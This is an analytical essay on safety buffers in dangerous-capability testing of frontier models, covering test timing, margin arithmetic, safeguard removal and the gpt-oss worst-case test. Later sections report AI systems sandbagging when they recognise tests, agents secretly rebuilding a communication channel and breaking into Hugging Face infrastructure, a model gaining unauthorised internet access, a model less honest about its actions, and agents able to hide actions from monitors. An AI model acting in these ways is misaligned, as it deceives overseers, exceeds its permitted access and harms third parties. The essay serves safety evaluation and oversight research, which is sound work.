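If the final model is tested, nobody has to forecast the effects of further training, and the developer doesn't have to argue that the tested version is similar enough to the final one. Outsiders have little reason to trust such forecasts, because companies almost never publish results from the same dangerous-capability test for an early version and a later one.

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* adds that companies sometimes have specialised internal versions that may outperform the general one, and apparently do not test those either. A commenter replied, and the author largely agreed, that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet at release, because people later fine-tune it and build better scaffolds. This weakens the case for relying on a final test alone, which still needs a buffer for weak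 elicitation and later enhancements.

The main objection to testing late is that the tests get rushed. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside evaluators sometimes get days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits, so they can't run large evaluations in the time they have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that little time and limited access can make evaluations less rigorous and their results less certain.

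Testers found some concerning capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025). A team with only a few days might have wrongly cleared the model even if it had tested the right version.

A company could avoid the rush by delaying the release, and supporters of final testing can fairly say that an early test should not excuse a deadline the company chose itself. But companies are under pressure to release, and a policy that works only when they resist it is fragile. An early test also protects against theft and misuse inside the company that a final test would come too late to prevent.

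Whether an early test or a rushed test of the final model is more accurate depends on what training remains. The early test misses any gains from later training, and the rushed test misses whatever the testers have no time to elicit. If only a little work on formats and refusals is left, a developer will probably learn more from two careful weeks with the checkpoint than from two hurried days with the final model. If a long run of reinforcement learning remains, the final model is the better one to test, even with less time.

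### Full tests early and a short check at the end

Most developers can run the slow tests on a late checkpoint, then repeat the automated ones on the final model. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini describes this plan. OpenAI ran its easily repeated tests throughout training and on intermediate post-trained checkpoints, then ran a final automated round on the versions it intended to release. METR spent 15 days on earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI says that outside assessors as a group received both early checkpoints and the final candidates.

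The final check tests the forecast. If the developer expected the last stage to add at most 15 tasks and the score rises by 20, the forecast was wrong and the slow tests are out of date. The Frontier Model Forum says an unexpectedly low score also deserves investigation, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

Refusals can make this check understate a model's capability. When OpenAI asked o3 and o4-mini detailed questions about making biological threats, the release candidates refused every question on operational planning, while the helpful-only versions scored above 20% in every category. On a test of correcting laboratory protocols, only the helpful-only o3 with web access beat the median expert. The final round therefore needs a helpful-only version of the final model, or questions that the model has no reason to refuse.

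A quick check also needs enough tasks to distinguish a real gain from chance. With 100 tasks per version, a rise from 34% to 44% is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, so chance could easily produce a rise that size or hide a real one. With 400 tasks per version, the same rise is about three times the standard error. Automated tasks are cheap to run, so the developer can save time by leaving out the human experts while still running many tasks.

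Test results are much weaker evidence about a model if the same tests guided its training, a problem the blogger nostalgebraist raises in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* about Anthropic's alignment tests for Claude 4. If a company tests many snapshots and adjusts the training until most of the tests pass, the model it then releases passes by construction.

Companies rarely train a model to be less capable, so the problem is smaller for capability tests, but a company can still choose a model that scored low by luck. Suppose the trigger is 40 out of 100 tasks. A model that solves 45% of tasks on average has about a 13% chance of scoring below the trigger in a single run. If the company tests five nearly identical candidates and their results vary independently, there is about an even chance that at least one will score below 40. The company should count the highest of the five scores and keep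 some tasks hidden from the team that trains the model.

### If the estimate proves wrong

Even a careful developer will sometimes underestimate a model. In 2023 Anthropic planned what it would do if it found that a model already in use could pass the dangerous-capability tests. It would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. It expected that it usually would not have to withdraw the model because, with the safety buffer, a model would pass the tests before it became dangerous.

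Reversing a release helps most when harm builds up slowly. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer who can quickly modify a deployment can gather evidence and still change its decision, but that this does little against sudden, severe harm that comes without warning. A company might notice a growing number of users attempting simple cyberattacks and restrict the model in time, but it might learn of a biological attack only after it happened.

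A developer can also start with a limited release. The Forum describes companies that give trusted partners early access or limit how much each user can do while the tests continue. Some add safeguards that would be sufficient for any plausible test result.

None of this helps once someone has stolen the weights or the company has published them.

### Which conditions can make up for others?

| Condition | Can the developer do without it? | What can make up for a weakness |
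|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Yes | A larger margin that also covers growth in pre-training |
| Limit on the remaining gain | No | A rough limit will do if the margin is wide |
| Full elicitation | Only in part | A larger margin or easier tasks, but not for missing basics |
| Margin larger than the possible gains | No | Only a full test of the final model |
| Quick tests on the final model | Only with a very wide margin | A high limit on the remaining gain |
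| Reversible release | Yes | A larger margin or stronger safeguards |

Without an upper limit on how much the model could still improve, a developer can't tell whether any margin is large enough. If the margin is smaller than the possible gain, the early test has not ruled out a dangerous model, however well the testers ran it. A reversible release reduces the harm from a mistake, but the test still hasn't ruled out a dangerous model.

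The quick tests are almost as important, because they are the only condition that can reveal a bad forecast before release. A developer far behind the frontier might manage without them, but has no good reason to skip them because they take so little effort.

### Three checkpoints

In the invented cyber test, a model is dangerous if it can solve 60 of 100 tasks. Suppose a developer has three models in training, each with the same stage of reinforcement learning still to come. Earlier gains from this stage were 5, 7, 9 and 12 tasks, so the developer sets the limit on the gain at 15. It allows 6 more tasks for weak elicitation and 8 for chance in the score. The example leaves out improvements that outsiders make after release. The total margin is 29 tasks, which puts the trigger at 60 − 29 = 31.

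| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12 | 34 | 50 |
| With the remaining training | up to 27 | up to 49 | up to 65 |
| With all three allowances | up to 41 | up to 63 | up to 79 |
| Is the early test enough? | Yes, with a quick final check | Not yet | No |

Checkpoint A is 19 tasks below the danger threshold even if everything goes wrong at once. The developer finishes training and reruns the automated tests. If the final model scores 27 or less, the developer can release it. A higher score would mean the limit was too low or the run was lucky, and the developer would have to find out which before releasing the model.

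**Checkpoint B** would have stayed below the old trigger of 40, but it could end up 3 tasks over the danger threshold. To narrow the uncertainty, the developer fine-tunes the checkpoint on similar tasks and improves the scaffold, which raises the score to 37% and cuts the allowance for elicitation from 6 points to 2. It also expands the test to 400 tasks, which cuts the allowance for chance from 8 points to 4. The worst case is now 37 + 15 + 2 + 4 = 58%, just below the threshold.

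Because the margin is so small, the release decision depends on the final check. The developer runs the 400 tasks on a helpful-only version of the finished model with the same scaffold, which replaces the forecast of the remaining training's effect with a measurement. If the model scores 45%, the worst case is 45 + 2 + 4 = 51%, and the developer can release it. If it scored 55%, it would exceed the 52% maximum that the developer had thought possible, and the worst case would be 61%. The developer would then have to treat the model as dangerous unless a full test showed otherwise.

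**Checkpoint C** could reach 65% through the remaining training alone, so even a better early test could not clear the finished model. The developer should put the safeguards for a dangerous model in place before it continues training, and it needs to run a full test at the end. That test might still clear the model. If the last stage adds only 2 points and the developer has narrowed the other allowances as it did for B, the worst case is 52 + 2 + 4 = 58%.

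## Must the buffer cover improvements made by outsiders after release?

The allowances for checkpoints A, B and C did not cover improvements made after release, but people keep finding ways to improve a model once they can use it. How much of this improvement the buffer must cover depends on who can change the model and whether the developer can still withdraw it.

| | Use through the company's servers | Fine-tuning service | Published or stolen weights |
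|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can change | Prompts, tools and scaffolds | The same, plus the weights, through training that the company runs | Everything |
| What the company can inspect | Requests and answers | Also the training data and the resulting model | Nothing |
| Can it withdraw access? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How long the buffer must last | Until the company has tested again and acted | Until the company has tested again and acted | As long as anyone has a copy |

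When a model runs only on the company's servers, the company can repeat its tests as prompts and scaffolds improve. If a result is bad, it can restrict the model or switch it off.

A fine-tuning service gives customers more power, since they can train the model on their own data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers have used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, as well as from Llama 2, whose weights are public. It argues that restricting open weights therefore misses the main weakness. But a company that runs the training can inspect the data, test the fine-tuned model and delete it. In 2023 Anthropic said that a company offering automated fine-tuning should filter the data for harmful content and check that the model's safety training still works. Checking the safety training would not reveal that a customer had made the model better at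 hacking, so the company would have to repeat its capability tests too.

Users can copy, modify and redistribute published weights without the developer's knowledge, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls their release irreversible. Stolen weights are in fewer hands, at least at first, but the developer can't get those back either.

The difference in time greatly affects *P*, the part of the buffer formula that covers post-training gains. At Lifland and colleagues' slowest rate, 4x a year, new enhancements would be worth 1.4x after three months but 64x after three years. *P* probably levels off eventually for any one base model, but nobody knows where.

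### Anthropic's 1% rule

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost could bring it to the danger threshold. It included this rule because someone might steal a model and fine-tune it. It expected that a thief could almost certainly undo the model's safety training within that budget, so a model's refusals had no effect on its classification.

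Of the 15 techniques and combinations for which Davidson and colleagues estimated a one-time cost, 11 fell below this limit, including four that needed no training. In one of the 11, a model wrote programming puzzles, solved them and trained on the solutions that worked. This cost about 0.04% as much as pre-training and had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 22.

Three entries exceeded the limit: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers, that same fine-tuning combined with a vote among several answers, and training on a larger model's explanations. Letting a model look up similar text as it writes cost at most 3.3% and may also have exceeded it. These exceptions matter because fine-tuning on the cleaned papers produced one of the largest gains in the survey.

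A percentage of training cost is also an odd way to describe what an attacker can afford. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, so 1% is $500,000. For a model that cost $1 million to train, the limit would be $10,000, which many more people could exceed. Someone who steals a $50 million model avoids that expense and might be willing to spend $5 million on improving it.

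The rule also leaves open how to count the compute used to run the model. In one of the programming experiments that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, a small model generated a million candidate solutions per problem and beat a model that had about 100 times its training compute but generated only a thousand. The extra attempts required no further training.

The rule did not cover techniques invented after the test, although Anthropic acknowledged that later advances in post-training might let a stolen model survive and spread on its own. It considered this risk small but said the size of future improvements was hard to estimate.

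### Removing refusals and adding skills

Someone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, which gives access to skills it already has, or train it to do things it couldn't do before. Removing refusals is so cheap that a developer should assume it will happen. The buffer is meant to estimate what the added training could achieve.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the effect of removing refusals from models of different sizes. They used Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards in two ways: by fine-tuning, in one version on only 51 examples, and by editing the weights directly, which needs no training. They then combined two measurements:

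effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge × share of harmful requests answered

Most of the original Llama models answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests in biology, so their effective dangerous capability was below 0.05 at almost every size. Without safeguards, the models answered up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed their accuracy, which was about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. If both models answered 95% of requests, their effective dangerous capability would be 0.52 and 0.81. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

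A developer that tested only the original models could have concluded that size made no difference to the danger, because the larger models' better refusals hid their greater knowledge.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude. They tested knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions, and a model that can answer these may still be unable to help with a real weapon. The questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would get 25% right by guessing and could still score 0.24. The study covers only two model families, and neither has safeguards designed to resist tampering.

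Removal by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while removal by editing the weights had almost no effect. An evaluator who used only the fine-tuned version might therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from the model.

Outsiders can also remove safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and a well-meaning company may then publish the fine-tuned model, which others could misuse.

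### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend at least $1 million on computation, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is at least 2% of GPT-4's estimated training cost, so this attacker is better funded than the one in Anthropic's rule.

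They began by training the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to make one version better at biology, with access to a web browser, and another better at cyberattacks, using practice hacking challenges. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold, and with other open-weight models.

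In biology, the training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this. On a separate set of tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3.

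After the cyber training, scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the additional methods the researchers tried added more than four points. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which OpenAI had already tried to train away.

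Repeated attempts would help an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. That many tries may be practical for someone searching public code for security flaws, but they would probably attract attention on a live system.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High" in either domain.

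Outsiders can't tell how far below "High" they were. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. The other one asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not tell METR what they were.

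The margin in biology seems to have been small. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a slightly later product, as "High" in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3, so it may also have been near the threshold.

### Can an enhanced version replace the buffer?

Testing a deliberately enhanced model replaces part of the buffer with a measurement. Suppose a model solves 25 of 100 tasks in the invented cyber test, and a version fine-tuned for hacking solves 36. The developer has now measured a gain of 11 tasks from this kind of fine-tuning. But the 24-task gap between 36 and the danger threshold of 60 still has to cover any improvements the developer didn't try.

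OpenAI's measurement left out quite a lot. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring biological data that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. A comparison with o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not reduced the biology data in the same way, suggests that this gain would not be easy to achieve. They also tested a near-final checkpoint, so OpenAI still needed to allow for the last stage of training.

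The study did not cover better-funded actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that version with most of the expensive work already done.

The test is most informative when the developer has already trained the released model thoroughly. OpenAI had done so with gpt-oss, which may be why further cyber training added so little. Outsiders have more room to improve a model released after only light post-training.

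### Open-weight releases in 2026

OpenAI's approach was unusual. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning are necessary before release. It also warns that current safeguards typically fail against the many ways outsiders can modify a model.

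Meta's *Muse Spark safety and preparedness report* concluded that the model's chemical and biological capabilities would probably be "high risk" without safeguards. Meta added several layers of protection and released the model in its own assistant, where the company controls access.

*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models designed to run on a laptop. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's description of one of these models, lists training to refuse harmful requests and covers chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Meta also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). If that model has the same biological skills as the original Muse Spark, the rating without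 safeguards would be the relevant one, because users could remove the refusals that helped justify the first release.

### Training methods invented later

Even a thorough worst-case test can become obsolete. Suppose a developer published a model's weights in early 2024, after removing its refusals, fine-tuning it with the best known methods and finding a wide safety margin. Reasoning training arrived later that year and brought large gains, and anyone could now try DeepSeek's published recipe on the old weights. A company that had kept the model on its own servers could have repeated its tests and restricted access.

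This argument applies most to a model with extensive pre-training and little post-training. Outsiders can't gain as much from reasoning training if the developer has already done a lot of it, and a weak base model may not improve enough to be dangerous. But a future method could exploit something that today's developers haven't thought to train, and no test can measure that gain before the method exists.

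### Will better models be available anyway?

The usual reply is that stronger models will be available by the time someone invents such a method, and attackers will use those instead. An old model adds to the danger only if an attacker can do more with it than with the alternatives. Defences may also improve in the meantime, which would raise the danger threshold.

OpenAI's results give this reply some support. On most biology tests, an existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the malicious fine-tuning. The researchers also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other models, but did not give those models the same training. They might have scored higher with it, so the comparison may overstate how much the release of gpt-oss matters.

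However, a stronger model is an alternative only if attackers can use it freely. A closed model with monitoring and refusals is a poor substitute for weights on an attacker's own computer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that the time until a comparable model comes out is not the same as how long withholding a model delays an attacker. Some people might attempt an attack only if the model were public and easy to use, and nobody has measured how many such people there are or how much harm they could do.

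The reply can also justify a series of small increases that together pass the danger threshold. If the best open model solves 55 tasks in the invented cyber test, a developer can publish one that solves 58 and say that it adds only three. The next developer can say the same about a model that solves 61, which is past the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of sequence and recommend considering absolute risk as well as added risk. In 2023 Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models as part of the baseline, because it feared a "race to the bottom".

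I find the reply convincing for a model well behind the best open ones, since an attacker who learned a new training method would get more from applying it to a stronger model. The reply is much weaker for the strongest open model and for weights stolen from a leading company, because attackers may have no comparable model when the new method appears. In those cases, the buffer has to cover future improvements by outsiders, and no developer has shown how to calculate its size.

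## What can a developer do when the buffer is used up?

A safety buffer works only while a developer can show through testing that a model is well below the danger threshold. By 2026, Anthropic could no longer show this for its newest models in biology, nor could OpenAI in cyberattacks. The companies then had to decide how to treat models that might already be dangerous.

### How a margin disappears

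A low score on a quick test of laboratory knowledge is reassuring, but a passing score doesn't show whether a model is safe. Models have passed these tests quickly. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, they reached human level on GPQA's science questions within a year of the test's release in 2023. On LAB-Bench, a biology test released in July 2024, o1-preview had scored 75% by September on questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

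A developer can write harder tests, but these may not stay useful for long or measure precisely. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which could hide much of a buffer.

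A model that recognises a test may also perform below its ability, which hides a dangerous skill, or obey rules it would break elsewhere, which makes a safeguard look reliable. In 2023 Anthropic expected that a more advanced model might conceal its capabilities in some tests. A buffer can't easily cover such errors, because nobody knows how large they are.

### Anthropic's plan from 2023

The policy that contained the 6x buffer also set out what Anthropic would do when a model reached the trigger. If the security measures for the next risk level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they weren't, it would pause training and investigate. The next step depended on what it found:

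- **The test was too cautious.** Anthropic would design new tests and update its policy before resuming training.
- **The model was close to the danger threshold.** Training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next risk level and put its security measures in place.
- **The model had already passed the threshold.** Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would decide whether the danger justified deleting them. A detailed review and a change of policy would follow.

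In the invented cyber test, a checkpoint that solved 43 of 100 tasks would exceed the trigger of 40 and lead to a pause. If the investigation showed that a model would have to solve 80 tasks, not 60, to be dangerous, Anthropic could raise the trigger and resume training. If 60 was correct, training would have to wait for better security.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said it would define each new danger threshold before training models that reached the previous one, so there would always be another buffer.

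The plan had no separate step for cases where the investigation could not establish whether a model had passed the threshold. Anthropic later faced this situation in biology.

### Treating a model as dangerous just in case

Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with such cases by applying the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof.

| Date | Model | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic applied its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards |
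| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI treated it as "High" |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyberattack | OpenAI treated it as "High" |
| August 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattack | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" |
| September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattack | OpenAI concluded that it was "Critical" |

Anthropic's safeguards included classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous content. The policy had given the company a reason to develop better classifiers, and Anthropic says it could apply all the safeguards at reasonable cost. OpenAI, too, was already planning and testing as though each new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity before it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

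This practice covers less than a safety buffer does. In the example with three checkpoints, the developer set its trigger at 31 tasks because it allowed 15 for the remaining training, 6 for weak elicitation and 8 for chance. A developer that acts only when the current checkpoint might be dangerous allows only for weak elicitation and chance, so its trigger is 60 − 6 − 8 = 46. A checkpoint that solves 45 tasks would pass, and the remaining training could then take it to 60 even if the test had measured it perfectly.

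The higher trigger may be enough for a model whose training has ended. During training, the developer must either stop when the model reaches the trigger or already have strong safeguards in place.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

Astra was still in development when OpenAI had to make this choice. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical". It had concluded this the night before from expert assessments and several days of internal tests, which it called preliminary. OpenAI therefore acted when Astra might already have been dangerous, rather than at a set distance below the threshold.

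OpenAI did not identify the checkpoint in this announcement or in the one on September 1. The benchmark results it published in September were for Astra with the access it planned to give approved cyber-defence users, not with the ordinary product's restrictions. Testing with that access is a sensible way to measure capability, but outsiders can't tell how much training separated the tested version from the released one.

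OpenAI held back several kinds of work in July and August:

- After the July break-in at Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.
- From August 7, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Many of these jobs were still on hold on August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
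- It delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until August 28, when new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on September 1.

By then, experts had seen Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" and released it in early September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

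OpenAI never adopted Anthropic's 2023 steps, but its restart on August 28 resembles the second outcome, in which training resumes once better security is in place. OpenAI did continue smaller-scale training before the restart. Anthropic had planned to lock down the weights of a model past the threshold and consider deleting them, whereas OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and sold access to its model.

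The safety of that release depends on the safeguards, because Astra has the dangerous skills. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would still have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and monitors accounts for suspicious activity across conversations.

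### Is the precaution worth its cost?

A developer gains time by acting before it has proof. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" 25 days before confirming that level, and it used the time to strengthen safeguards that the model turned out to need.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop harmless work, including work by people defending computer systems. It also estimated that its new monitoring during research used about 20% as much computation as the model activity it monitored.

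The precaution is also less persuasive than a clear finding of danger. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince governments and other companies to act. Because it was unsure whether its models had passed the thresholds, it could make only a weak case.

A company can take this precaution only if the stronger safeguards exist. Anthropic had them in May 2025. For later risk levels, it cites a RAND report which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible". A company that cannot build the required safeguards must either pause or continue without them.

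Moving a model up a level as a precaution also leaves less room before the next threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026 and could no longer rule out "Critical" six months later. "Critical" is the highest level in its framework, so OpenAI can't place a still more capable model at a higher one.

### Harm during a test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why a test before release can come too late. The test itself led OpenAI's models to compromise the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's services, though Hugging Face had no part in the test. According to CSIS, the company had to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events to find out what happened.

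OpenAI noticed the earlier cooperation between models in training only after it caused an outage, according to the timeline cited by CSIS. Within days of the repair, agents rebuilt their communication channel, and they later used it during the break-in.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models at "Critical", but this rule would not have helped in the Hugging Face break-in. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical", and it was not involved. The models that broke in therefore did serious damage without having reached that level.

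A buffer below "Critical" might have brought in safeguards earlier, but only if OpenAI had applied them to the tests themselves. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the incident. But good elicitation means running a model in its most dangerous form, so dangerous-capability tests need stronger containment than ordinary use.

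By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

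### From "it can't" to "it can't get away with it"

If a developer can't show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, it needs another argument for continuing. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the argument would shift from saying a model can't do harm to saying it can't do harm while closely observed. Developers would then have to test the safeguards. In a control evaluation, for example, people, often with help from AI, act as a model trying to defeat its safety measures, and testers check whether the actual model could carry out their plan.

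OpenAI has tested whether Astra would try to break out at all. It gave the model very difficult or impossible tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems. In a simulation of the original test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but even 100 runs without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate as high as 3%. The result would also be weaker evidence if Astra had recognised that it was being tested.

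A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers make a safety case for developing a model as well as for releasing it.

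OpenAI moved towards this idea after another escape. In September 2026, a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on October 1, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its long-term aim was full safety cases, but it acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be difficult, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

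The guidelines ask developers to show that they have made the model less likely to misbehave, contained it and set up monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They also recommend keeping records that nobody can alter and measuring how often models recognise tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would have to approve the run.

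This approach still needs a margin. OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from a training run to attack the environment that contains the run. Even if one checkpoint fails to escape, a stronger version may succeed after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The environment must therefore be able to hold a more capable model than the one that tested it, and the developer must repeat the test as training continues.

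The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use by employees or customers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed them but doubted that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, and he worried about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even when safeguards had stopped it. That would be useful for a margin, because blocked attempts can show a developer the problem before one succeeds.

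OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that evidence about behaviour can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, but later that month it announced that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse on alignment tests. The newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. A developer that relies on good behaviour instead of a capability margin therefore has to test that behaviour in each new version.

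### Safety cases in use

By November 2026, OpenAI required an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent, as Raj reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). A central system checks whether each job may continue and can stop its output within 35 seconds. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

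These rules are stricter than a single test before release, but their value depends on how demanding the reviewers are and whether the safeguards work. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

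Outside researchers will be able to check more of this work. In November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to material such as checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers this a good start but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.
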